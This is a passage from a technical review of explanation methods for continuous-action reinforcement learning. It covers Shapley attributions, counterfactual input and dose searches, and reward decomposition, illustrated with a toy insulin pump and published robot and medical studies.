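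The second obstacle is the amount of computation, which also doesn't depend on the type of action. Each extra input doubles the number of coalitions, so the arm policy trained by Ikeshima's team, with 13 inputs, has 8,192. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to predict the policy's output when some of its inputs are hidden, and another to predict the Shapley values directly, which avoids going through the coalitions for each new state. They define the method for the probabilities of discrete actions. Extending it to doses looks straightforward, since a network trained with squared error to predict the mean action from partial inputs would learn the averages that the continuous policy game needs.

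### What stands in for an unknown input

Averaging over the states that fit the known inputs is called conditional replacement. The alternative, marginal replacement, keeps the known inputs and fills in the others from randomly drawn states, whether or not the combined values fit together. The two methods can give quite different explanations of the same policy.

Suppose that the toy pump also receives a signal when the patient logs a meal, and that its rule ignores the signal. Let its records contain just two situations, equally common: a steady 150 with no meal, where it delivers 0.6, and 200 and rising by 2 after a meal, where it delivers 2.6. The average is 1.6, so an explanation of the second dose has 1.0 unit per hour to divide:

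| Replacement | Glucose | Change | Meal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under conditional replacement, the three inputs share the credit equally because any one of them identifies the patient's situation. The meal signal gets a third of the credit, although the rule never uses it. Conditional replacement has the same effect in the road-sign example of Beechey and colleagues, where the arrow and the distance each get 0.25 of the credit for a right turn because either one identifies the junction.

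Beechey and colleagues still prefer conditional replacement. They argue that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, so ignored inputs are rare, and that marginal replacement can query the policy on impossible states. For a robot arm, it might combine the joint angles of one pose with the hand position of another, and the network's output for such a state has no clear meaning. These problems are real, but it is hard to accept an explanation that credits an unused meal signal with determining the policy's output, however informative the signal is about the patient. A display that uses conditional values should at least make clear that they describe the information inputs carry, not how the policy uses them.

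Medical inputs often overlap in this way. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP, the most widely used software for estimating Shapley values, can divide credit arbitrarily between closely related measurements such as systolic and mean arterial blood pressure.

Some inputs are known to affect others, and an explanation can use this information. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) trained a robot arm with DDPG to push or pull a lever to a target angle. The policy had eight inputs, including the joint angles and the distance from the hand to the lever. Marginal SHAP gave more credit to the distance. A causal version, in which they specified that the joint angles determine the distance, gave more to the joint angles because moving a joint changes the action both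 directly and through the distance. They found the causal version closer to human intuition, which supports its plausibility. However, it required them to list the inputs in causal order, and the software imposed some causal links that they knew to be false.

### Several outputs at once

Remman and colleagues drew a separate chart for each of the arm's four outputs. This is the safest approach, but it produces a lot of numbers. Ikeshima's policy, with 13 inputs and seven joints, would need 91 attributions for a single action. Each chart also has to be interpreted separately. For example, one of the arm's outputs opens the gripper if it is 0 or more and closes it otherwise, so an input that raises this output from 0.2 to 0.9 gets a large attribution even though the gripper opens either way.

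Some researchers combine the outputs into one number first. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to control up to three industrial air compressors in a simulation built from factory measurements. The policy receives the air pressure, demand forecasts and each compressor's current load. The researchers averaged the size of the slopes over 800 random states, and applied SHAP to 120 test states with 1,024 random states as the background. Both methods ranked pressure first in every set-up. With three compressors and three forecasts, SHAP ranked one compressor's load above the nearest forecast, but the slopes gave the opposite order.

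Their SHAP values explain the sum of the compressors' outputs. By the linearity axiom, an input's SHAP value for the sum equals the total of its SHAP values for each compressor, so opposite effects cancel. If an input moved a third of the load from one compressor to another of the same size, its SHAP value would be zero. That may be acceptable for explaining total air supply. But for the arm that keeps a cup level by moving two joints in opposite directions, the movements sum to zero, so every input would have a SHAP value of zero.

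Squaring the outputs before adding them prevents this cancellation. *GRAF-VLA* (2026), which explains robot policies that generate movements with a flow, sums the squared action outputs over all the refinement steps. For each of eight numbers that describe the robot's state, it multiplies the number by the slope of this sum with respect to it, then converts the results into shares. However, the slope of a² is zero when an output a is zero, so an input gets almost no credit for keeping a joint still. The shares also don't show whether an input pushes a joint up or down.

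Bezold and colleagues also varied the demand forecast step by step and plotted the response. With one compressor, the output rose smoothly, but with three it jumped at the levels of demand where the policy started another compressor. A slope shows such a jump only if the state lies right on it, so averaged slopes can understate the importance of the input that triggers the switch. The network also has a memory component, and a ranking of current inputs leaves out the influence of the information stored there.

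In a further test, they stopped training after five rounds, and SHAP then ranked a compressor's load first among the inputs. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. That seems too strong, because the ranking may have accurately described a bad policy, and finding out that a policy relies on the wrong input is one of the best reasons to calculate attributions.

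For walking robots, the influence of each input on the action also changes from moment to moment. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) divides the running motion of the simulated HalfCheetah into ten phases. For each phase, it fits a readable model to the policy's actions and draws a heat map of every input against every output. In one phase, the height and vertical speed of the torso and the angles of the thighs strongly influenced the joints. *Mind the Phase* (2026) uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row per output and one column per input. It summarises the table by its effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which the outputs respond to the inputs, and recommends calculating this separately for when the legs are mostly swinging and when they are mostly bearing weight.

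### When the average hides the decision

The continuous policy game explains the mean of a policy with a fixed spread, but the spread often depends on the state, as in SAC and the standard Gaussian policy of *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026). Suppose a noisy sensor reading made a pump's policy vary the rate by 0.5 instead of 0.1 around the same mean of 2.6. An attribution of the mean would assign that reading a value of zero. Computing separate Shapley values for the spread solves this.

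Attribution is harder when a policy's action distribution has several peaks, because the policy may almost never take its average action. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a diffusion policy midway between opposite goals moves toward one of them, although its average action is close to no movement.

Attributing the mean action to the inputs can miss the most important input. For example, a robot arm might move straight ahead (0) when its path is clear, and go left (−1) or right (+1) with equal probability when there is an obstacle. The mean action is 0 in both cases, so with a clear path as the reference, the obstacle gets a Shapley value of zero even though it is the only reason for the detour.

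Two other targets give sensible answers. The first is the probability of a kind of action, such as going straight. The obstacle lowers this probability from 1 to 0, which explains why the arm left its path. This is the method used for discrete actions, and it requires someone to decide which movements count as straight. The second target is the single action that results from a fixed random draw, and it explains the movement that an observer saw. If the draw sends the arm right, the obstacle gets a credit of +1, and if it sends the arm left, the credit is −1.

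### Muscles, values and discrete doses

Attributions can also show how a policy changes as it learns. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a simulated arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and passes credit back through the network one layer at a time while keeping the total constant. They then added up the credit for vision and for proprioception, the sense of the arm's own joint angles and forces.

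The trained policies relied more on proprioception than on vision. The buttons never moved, so a policy could learn where to reach without looking at them. To test this explanation, Beylier and colleagues trained new policies with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. The buttons received significantly more attribution in these policies, and the gradient method showed the same increase. But the moving task was much harder, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the fixed task, so the two groups also differed in how well they had learned. The totals also combine the commands to all 26 muscles, so they can't show which muscles' commands depended on vision.

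Other attributions explain a value estimate or an outcome rather than the action. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates Shapley values for the critic's estimate of a state's value and uses them to guide training on continuous control tasks. These values show which inputs raise the predicted return, but such an input may have no effect on behaviour. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) attributes a robot's success at a whole task to the different types of input it receives, by altering them while the robot works.

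Much recent Shapley work is still about discrete actions, even where the title suggests otherwise. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends an earlier method from two actions to "multi-action settings", meaning longer lists of actions, such as the nine moves in Ms. Pac-Man. Dosing studies also use discrete actions. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* applies SHAP to insulin recommendations from a deep Q-network, which chooses from a list. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses SHAP to find which patient measurements drive the recommended steroid dose, and reports the doses in categories.

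## Counterfactual explanations

An attribution divides the toy controller's rate of 2.6 units per hour between the glucose level and its rise. A clinician may instead want to know what would have made the rate lower, or whether a lower rate would have been better for the patient. Counterfactual explanations answer such questions by describing what would have happened with different inputs or actions. Running the policy again with changed inputs answers the first question, and predicting the result of changed actions can answer the second.

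### Changing the inputs

At glucose 200 and change +2, when would the toy controller have delivered less than 2 units per hour? The rise contributes 1.0, so the level must contribute less than 1.0, which happens once glucose is below 170. Other answers are also correct:

| What may differ | The rate falls below 2 when |
|---|---|
| The glucose level, with the same rise | Glucose is below 170 |
| The rise, with the same glucose level | The change is below +0.8 |
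| The latest reading, with the previous one still 198 | The latest reading is below about 198.8 |

The two inputs are linked because the change is the latest glucose reading minus the previous one. A glucose of 170 with a change of +2 implies a previous reading of 168, so the first row describes a patient whose glucose was already lower. In the last row, a small drop in the latest reading lowers both inputs. An error of just over 1 mg/dL in that reading would be enough to lower the rate from 2.6 to 2.

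For a neural network, nobody can solve the formula by hand, so a program has to search for the alternative input. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, speed up this search with a linear model tree. The tree imitates the network by dividing the possible states into regions, each with its own linear formula. Starting from the region that contains the current state x, the program visits other regions in order of their closeness in the tree. In each one, it looks for a state x′ that is close to x but has a very different output y′. Apart from a term meant to favour changing few inputs, it minimises

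|x − x′| − (y − y′)²

The program then runs the network on x′ and reports the network's action instead of the tree's. The statement about the network is therefore true even if the tree imitates the network badly, although a bad tree may miss a closer alternative.

Gjærum and colleagues tested this on a pendulum and on a simulated vessel docking in a harbour. The vessel's policy takes eight inputs and sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. Finding an explanation took 0.21 seconds on average for the pendulum and 0.036 seconds for the vessel, which is fast enough to use while the machine is running.

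The result depends heavily on how the formula weights input changes against output changes. In the toy controller's raw units, lowering glucose by 30 mg/dL adds 30 to the value being minimised, while the resulting 0.6 fall in the rate subtracts only 0.36, its square. The inputs and outputs would need rescaling before the formula gave useful answers. A user can also request a particular action Y, and the program should then look for an output close to Y. The printed formula subtracts the squared distance to Y, so minimising it would push the output away from Y, and the minus sign is probably a mistake.

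Some of the alternative states were physically impossible. The pendulum's inputs include the horizontal and vertical position of its free end, which always lies on a circle. Changing only one coordinate gives a simple explanation but almost always moves the end off the circle. Replacing the two coordinates with the pendulum's angle solved this. The vessel has more inputs and more complicated links between them, so Gjærum and colleagues expect a similar fix to be much harder.

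Impossible inputs are a bigger problem for a robot that senses its surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) studied the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its policy, trained with SAC, receives 180 distance readings and the distance and direction of a goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Neighbouring readings often come from the same object. When DiCE, an existing method, changed the readings without accounting for this, the result looked like noise.

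Remman and Lekkas search over arrangements of obstacles instead of LiDAR readings. Their program places virtual circles and rectangles around the robot, calculates what the LiDAR would measure, and runs the policy on the result. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best arrangements. The user asks for a range of actions, such as any forward speed between −1 and 0, because an exact speed would be hard to match and rarely matters. An arrangement gets no penalty if the policy's action falls within the range. Otherwise, the penalty is the distance from the action to the nearest edge of the range.

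In one test, the real robot faced an open path to its goal, and the user asked what would make it reverse. The researchers generated ten obstacle arrangements, and the four they show all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they put a cardboard box there, the robot started by reversing. In a simulated test, they asked why the robot turned left instead of right when a box was ahead. All 100 arrangements generated to make it turn right had obstacles only on the left, which suggests that the policy turns left by default.

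In both tests with the real robot, the search gave no weight to staying close to the original readings, so the explanations show changes that are enough to alter the action, not the smallest ones. The searches took about 206 and 40 seconds, which suits debugging better than live use.

The other real-world test shows a more basic limitation, which is that a counterfactual can be right about the robot's next action but a poor guide to what it does after that. The robot was reversing from a large box, and the researchers wanted to trick it into driving forward and crashing. The program suggested adding more obstacles in front. When they added a smaller box, the robot moved forward at first but then manoeuvred around both boxes.

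### Changing the actions

To find out whether another action would have been better, a program has to follow that action's consequences over time. Saulières found only six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual sequence. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as Atari games. The TurtleBot3 tests are an exception.

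The simplest approach is to change one action and watch what happens. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this for a simulated car on a highway, which can speed up, slow down, change lanes in either direction or do nothing. The car takes its second-best action once, then follows its policy for seven steps. A video shows this path alongside the original one.

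In one study, 115 participants judged which of two rewards mattered more in the car's decisions. They were right 42% of the time with the videos, 45% with charts of the car's expected rewards, and 64% with both. Amitai and colleagues say the videos and the charts were each better than guessing, but with two options, guessing should give about 50%. In a second study, where everyone saw all three formats, 57% ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, although participants again gave the most correct answers with the combination.

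Amitai and colleagues warn that with continuous actions, a single change is often negligible or easy to reverse. If the toy pump lowered its rate for only three minutes, the policy could make up for it at the next step. *TalkToAgent* (2025) addresses this by holding the alternative action for a period the user chooses. It also lets users ask about a smoother sequence of actions or a different control strategy.

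Another approach is to search for the sequence with the highest expected reward that differs from the original in at most k actions. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) applies this method to the records of 73 patients in therapy for depression, where each action was the theme of a weekly session. With three changes allowed, the expected outcome improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient whose depression had started to worsen, the method recommended replacing some sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on behaviour, which a clinical psychologist considered sensible.

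### Keeping the circumstances the same

Knowing what usually happens after an action is not enough for this kind of explanation. As *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) puts it, a counterfactual has to replay the same episode and change only the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that glucose after an hour is

next glucose = glucose − 10 × rate + u

where u stands for everything else that affected the patient. At glucose 200 and a rate of 2.6, the formula gives 174 + u. If the actual reading was 204, then u was 30, perhaps because of a snack. With the same snack and a rate of 3.6, the reading would have been 194, so the extra unit per hour would have lowered it by 10. A fresh simulation without the snack would give 164. Comparing that with 204 would credit the insulin with a fall of 40.

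*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) applies a more elaborate version of this calculation to sepsis. Neural networks predict the patient's next measurements and how much they vary. The method works out the value of u at each step of the record, then keeps those values fixed while it changes the doses. The method assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the doctors' choices and the patient's condition.

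In this study, the patient's measurements are continuous, but the doses come from a 5 × 5 grid. Even with so few doses, changing up to three of 12 decisions allows more than three million sequences. The researchers prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Their search avoids most of the sequences by calculating upper limits on how good an outcome each partial sequence could still lead to.

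Across 15,992 patients, the best treatment sequence with up to three changes would have improved the total of an organ-failure score by a median of 5%. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez conclude that most treatment was close to optimal. This conclusion holds only within their learned model and for small numbers of changes. The method may be more useful for finding unusual cases for doctors to review, such as the 176 patients with a predicted improvement of at least 15%.

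When the states are discrete, the record does not determine u in this way. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a model called Gumbel-Max, which scores each possible next state by adding a random number to the logarithm of its probability, then selects the state with the highest score. The observed outcome narrows down the possible values of the random numbers. However, *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which this model changes the probabilities of two outcomes even though the record contains no information about which is more likely. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) instead calculates lower and upper bounds on the probabilities, for cases where the original transition probabilities are uncertain too.

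### Searching over continuous doses

Counting changed actions doesn't work well for continuous doses, because adding 0.001 units would count as much as doubling the dose. Dong and colleagues therefore measure how far apart two sequences are. If the original doses are a₀, a₁, … and the alternatives are a′₀, a′₁, …, the distance is

D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

The distance measures each change relative to the original dose, and the small constant δ prevents division by zero. In the paper's example of an hour of insulin dosing, the best alternative has a distance of 1.13 over 20 doses. That distance could come from changing every dose by about 6%, or from leaving 19 unchanged and more than doubling one. A clinician would probably see those as very different plans.

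The formula also assigns large distances to small changes near zero. With δ = 0.01, moving from 0 to 0.1 gives a distance of 10, while moving from 2 to 2.1 gives 0.05. The distance also depends on direction, since moving from 0.1 to 0 gives only 0.91. Pumps often deliver nothing for a while, and at those times the method would tend not to suggest a small dose, even if it were the most useful change. Dividing by the pump's maximum rate instead would give equal changes equal distances.

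Let τ be the original trajectory (its states and actions), τ′ an alternative with the same starting state, and G the total reward. The problem is to find the τ′ that

minimises D, subject to G(τ′) > G(τ)

Any improvement satisfies this condition, however small. Suppose a single rate decides the outcome, its reward is 10 − (a − 2.6)², and the original rate was 2.0. Then 2.01 is better than 2.0, but 2.001 is also better and closer, so there is no closest solution. Dong and colleagues replace the condition with a trade-off and maximise

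G(τ′) − λD

λ sets how much a change in dose counts against a gain in reward. In the example, with δ = 0.01, the method recommends a rate of about 2.35 when λ = 1. When λ = 3, it recommends keeping the original rate of 2.0, although other rates would give a higher reward. Whoever sets λ therefore influences whether the original dose appears to need improvement.

Searching all trajectories directly would require knowing how the patient responds to every dose. Dong and colleagues instead train a new policy μ to produce the alternatives. Because chance affects what happens, the same policy can produce many trajectories. The problem asks for the single best one, but no existing method optimises that directly, so they maximise the average:

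E[G(τ′(μ)) − λD]

They argue that a policy with a high average will probably also have a high best result, since returns usually stay close to their average, but this is not always true. Suppose the original hour scored 12.8 and two new policies change the doses equally. One always scores 13, while the other scores 14 one time in ten and 11 otherwise. The second policy is the better solution to the original problem because it can reach 14, although its average is only 11.3. For a clinician, the first is probably the better explanation because its improvement is reliable, but it shows how to raise the average score rather than the best possible one.

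The training extends TD3, which improves an actor by following the slope of a critic:

1. Pick a recorded trajectory and start the simulator from its first state.
2. Let the new policy choose the actions, with some noise for exploration, until the trajectory is as long as the original.
3. Subtract λD from the last reward.
4. Store the steps and update the critics and the actor as TD3 normally does.

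After training, the policy can produce alternatives for new records without another search. But the actor receives only the current state, not the original doses it is supposed to stay close to. If two records pass through the same state with different doses, it has to recommend the same dose for both. The critics have the same limitation, although the penalty depends on every dose in the sequence. The penalty also arrives only at the end, which Dong acknowledges may limit the feedback during training in AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025).

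Some actions may have to stay fixed. For example, a doctor might require a pump to deliver 0.03 units every three minutes whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. Dong and colleagues handle such rules by removing the constrained states from the new policy's problem. When the patient enters one of these states, the simulator applies the fixed rule until the patient reaches an unconstrained state, where the policy chooses again. The policy still learns from what happens in between, so it can adjust its earlier doses to allow for the rule.

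### Insulin and Lunar Lander

Dong and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land using a main engine and side boosters. They generated the original trajectories with a policy trained with PPO and cut them into segments of 20 steps, which is one hour in the insulin task. The training and test sets each had 18 segments for insulin and 12 for Lunar Lander.

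The evaluation consisted of seven trials of each method, with ten alternatives generated for every test segment. A segment counted as a success if at least one alternative had a higher reward than the original. The baseline ran the PPO policy again from the same starting state, with no further training. The table gives the average success rate for one patient or gravity setting and for three.

| Method | Insulin, one patient | Insulin, three patients | Lander, one gravity | Lander, three gravities |
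|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed actions | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| PPO policy acts in constrained states | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Fixed action in constrained states | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Baseline: PPO policy run again | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The method clearly helped in Lunar Lander when it could change every action. It did worst there when the engines had to stay off at sideways speeds between −0.18 and 0.18. Under this rule, with one gravity setting, it succeeded half as often as the baseline, which had no such restriction. Dong and colleagues suggest that the same kind of rule did less harm in insulin dosing because insulin acts slowly and for a long time, whereas an engine affects the spacecraft at once.

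The gains for insulin are small. With one patient, the difference between 0.53 and 0.44 amounts to fewer than two of the 18 test segments. With three patients, the difference between 0.44 and 0.39 is less than one segment. AIhub gives the success rate as "over 50–80%", which is higher than any of the results for three patients.

The baseline also shows that a segment can easily count as a success. For one patient, rerunning the original policy without searching for better doses beat the recorded hour of insulin dosing in 44% of cases. Having ten attempts makes a lucky success more likely. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of beating the original, at least one would do so 65% of the time.

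A second measure is how often the method's best alternative gained more reward, relative to its distance, than the baseline's best. Without fixed actions, this happened in 67% of cases for one patient and 86% for three. In Lunar Lander, it happened in 38% of cases with one gravity setting and 94% with three. So with one gravity setting, the baseline's best alternative usually offered at least as good a trade-off between reward and distance, even though the method found improvements much more often.

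### What a better sequence can explain

The comparison covers only an hour, but insulin can act for several hours. Extra insulin might bring high glucose down within the hour but cause dangerously low glucose afterwards. The hour's total reward would not include that harm, so a clinician would need to see a longer simulation before accepting that the alternative is better.

The method also depends on a simulator, which is itself a causal model of insulin's effects on the body, although Dong and colleagues present the method as avoiding the causal models that Tsirtsis and colleagues need. To rerun an hour of a real patient's treatment, the simulator would need quantities that a glucose sensor doesn't measure, such as the insulin still under the skin. The algorithm also doesn't keep chance events the same, so any randomness in the simulator can make an alternative look better or worse for reasons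 unrelated to the doses.

When the method finds no better sequence, the original doses may still have been poor, because the training may have missed an improvement or the penalty may have outweighed it. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses counterfactuals to support an agent's choices by showing that the alternatives do worse. In Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, every alternative tested against one selected trajectory took longer. This is good evidence against those alternatives, but with continuous actions there are always infinitely many others.

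Even a reliable improvement doesn't explain why the policy chose the original doses, because the search uses only the record of what the policy did. It would suggest the same alternative if a nurse had set the same doses by hand.

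## Explaining an action by the rewards behind it

Most rewards have several parts. A reward for insulin dosing might subtract points for high glucose, low glucose and abrupt changes in the infusion rate. A rate that helps with one of these can make another worse, so a clinician may want to know which part of the reward accounts for the chosen rate. The critic's estimate of the return can't show this, because it combines all the parts in one number.

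Reward decomposition keeps them separate. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of m components:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_m R_m(s, a)

The Q-function is then the same weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + w_m Q_m(s, a)

Each Qᵢ is the Q-function for component i alone. The formula holds because the return adds up rewards over both time steps and components, and the order of addition makes no difference. Each component can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the total reward is their sum.

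### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain why an agent prefers one discrete action to another by subtracting the second action's value from the first's for each component of the reward. They call the resulting list a reward difference explanation. If it is long, they shorten it to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. With advantages of 5, 3 and 1 and a disadvantage of 6, the first two advantages are enough.

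Explaining an action by its reward components only works if every component describes the same policy. An earlier method called HRA calculates each component as if the agent will later do whatever is best for that component alone. In a small grid game, an agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Stepping up to the treasure would have ended the game, while the value of staying included gold that the agent could collect later but never went to get. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component using the same next action, the one with the highest total value. With continuous actions, the actor supplies a single next action for all the components, so this problem doesn't arise.

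The comparison itself is harder to carry over. Suppose that in some state a pump's critic has three components:

- Q₁ = −(a − 2)², for avoiding high glucose
- Q₂ = −4(a − 1)², for avoiding low glucose
- Q₃ = 100, a bonus for keeping the pump running, which is the same at every rate

The total is highest at 1.2 units per hour. The reason for choosing 1.2 depends on which other rate someone compares it with:

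| Compared with | High glucose | Low glucose | Bonus | Total advantage of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.61 | +0.84 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 1.0 | +0.36 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | −0.64 | +3.84 | 0 | 3.20 |

The pump chose a rate of 1.2 over 1.0 to avoid high glucose and over 2.0 to avoid low glucose, and both explanations are correct. With four settings, a display could show all three comparisons, but a continuous rate has infinitely many alternatives. Comparing 1.2 with a nearby rate, such as 1.21, shows only that the two aims are in balance. Saulières describes using the method in human-robot collaboration to compare two actions related to the robot's speed. Speed is naturally continuous, so someone has to choose which two speeds to compare.

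### One critic output for each reward

SAC-D, the extension of SAC by MacGlashan and colleagues, learns the components for continuous actions. Its critic has one output per component, and each output learns from its own reward, using the target

yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action drawn from the policy. To train the actor, the program adds the outputs together and applies SAC's usual rule. SAC's bonus for randomness becomes an extra component, so part of each action's value has no medical or physical meaning. The printed algorithm adds the logarithm of the action's probability where standard SAC subtracts it, which is probably a misprint.

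A simple version of this did significantly worse than SAC, so MacGlashan and colleagues made two changes. The first was to how the method uses the two critics that SAC trains to counteract overestimation. SAC-D finds the critic with the lower total and uses all of its estimates. Suppose one critic estimates 5 and 1 for two components, for a total of 6, and the other estimates 2 and 3, for a total of 5. SAC-D uses 2 and 3. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately would give 2 and 1, and their total of 3 is lower than either critic's. SAC-D's rule corrects overestimation in the total, where it is a problem because the actor maximises the total.

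The second change is to use conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) to train the network layers that all the components share. An update to these layers that reduces one component's error can increase another's. CAGrad reweights the components' gradients at each step to maximize the improvement of the component that improves least.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared these versions with SAC on eight simulated tasks: Lunar Lander, an easy and a hard version of a two-legged walker, and five tasks with other robots. They ran each method ten times per task, using settings already published for SAC. With both changes, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC overall, though its scores varied more. It was clearly better on the hard walker.

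Without CAGrad, SAC-D did much worse than the other methods on Ant, the four-legged robot. Episodes on Ant rarely end early, so the critic had few examples of early endings and made very large errors on them. Removing early endings from the task eliminated most of the gap. But CAGrad slowed training. On the hard walker, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26.

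### Influence

With the components separated, it is possible to ask how much each one affects the action. MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's influence as the distance between the action of the best policy and the action of the best policy without that component. Calculating this exactly would mean training a new agent for every component. A first approximation keeps the existing critic and removes component i from the sum:

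influence of i = ‖argmax Q(s, a) − argmax Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here argmax means the action with the highest value, and Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i. The approximation changes only the current action, since Q₋ᵢ still assumes that the original policy takes over afterwards. For the pump it gives:

| Component removed | Its value at 1.2 | Best rate without it | Influence | Its slope at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
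| High glucose | −0.64 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +1.6 |
| Low glucose | −0.16 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Bonus | 100 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus has by far the largest value but no influence on the dose. The low-glucose component has the most influence, despite having the smallest value. A chart of the components' values would therefore mislead a clinician about what determines the dose. However, a bonus for staying in operation can have a lot of influence when it depends on the action, as when one action would make a robot fall and end the episode.

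Finding the best action is slow when there are many action dimensions, so a second approximation replaces each search with one small step up the slope. Both steps start from the actor's own output ā and have size λ. Their difference is

Iᵢ = λ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

with the slopes taken with respect to the action. Because the two totals differ only by component i, this is simply λ times the size of that component's weighted slope at ā. MacGlashan and colleagues usually divide each result by the sum over all components to get shares.

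In the pump example, the slopes at 1.2 are +1.6 and −1.6, so high and low glucose each get a share of 50%, even though removing low glucose moves the best rate four times as far as removing high glucose. Two components that depend on the action always tie at a peak inside the allowed range, because their slopes must cancel out. With three or more components, none can have a share above half. A larger share means that the actor's output is not at such a peak, perhaps because the action is at its limit or the actor is still learning. If the actor delivered 1.5 instead of 1.2, the shares would be 20% and 80%.

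The gradient version is therefore good at identifying components that don't matter, like the bonus, but less reliable for ranking the ones that do. This shortcut isn't needed for a single dose, because searching one dimension for the peaks is quick. Keeping the signs of the slopes, which the formula discards, would also help, because they show that the high-glucose component favours a higher rate and the low-glucose component a lower one.

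### A robot that stood still

In the hard walker task, a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. It is rewarded for moving forward and penalized for falling, using its motors and moving its head. Early in training, the robot often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and that the critic predicted almost no forward reward. Random movements are far more likely to make the robot fall than walk, so the penalty was probably discouraging it from exploring.

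To fix this, they started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it towards 1. The robot made more progress early on and learned faster. This is stronger evidence than the influence chart alone, because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour.

Results from Lunar Lander suggest that the discrete and continuous methods can lead to similar conclusions. Designers often add *shaping rewards*, which are extra points that guide learning, such as those for approaching the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared pairs of discrete engine commands and were surprised that shaping rewards almost entirely governed the choices. In the continuous version, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed remained a large influence throughout training. Both teams considered this a possible problem, since the real goal is to land safely.

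### Errors in the critic

Reward decomposition explains the critic's estimates, which may be wrong. In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, although the actual return did not. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent observes changes in the meantime. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving raised the correlation between predictions and returns at the end of the episode from 0.52 to 0.996. In another test, the critic sometimes predicted a positive value for crashing, which can only lose points. An ordinary critic estimates only the total, which would have hidden both errors, so decomposition at least makes a critic easier to check.

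Even when the critic is accurate, the actor's output can differ from the action the critic scores highest. If the actor delivered 1.5 in the pump example, the influences of 0.2 and 0.8 would still describe the critic's best rate of 1.2, not the rate the patient receives. An engineer can detect this by comparing the two rates.

*TalkToAgent* uses a simulator instead of the critic to explain a SAC agent that sets the voltages of two water pumps to keep two tanks at their target levels. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each component of the reward separately, and the simulator then shows how much of each component the agent will collect and when. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits expected rewards by component and time.

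In one case, *TalkToAgent* concluded from such a chart that the agent initially concentrated on the second tank. The chart alone can't establish this, because the early errors in the first tank might have been unavoidable. A separate simulation in which the pumps did the opposite provides better evidence. The first tank improved at once, but the second tank and overall control got worse.

### Split critics in recent robots

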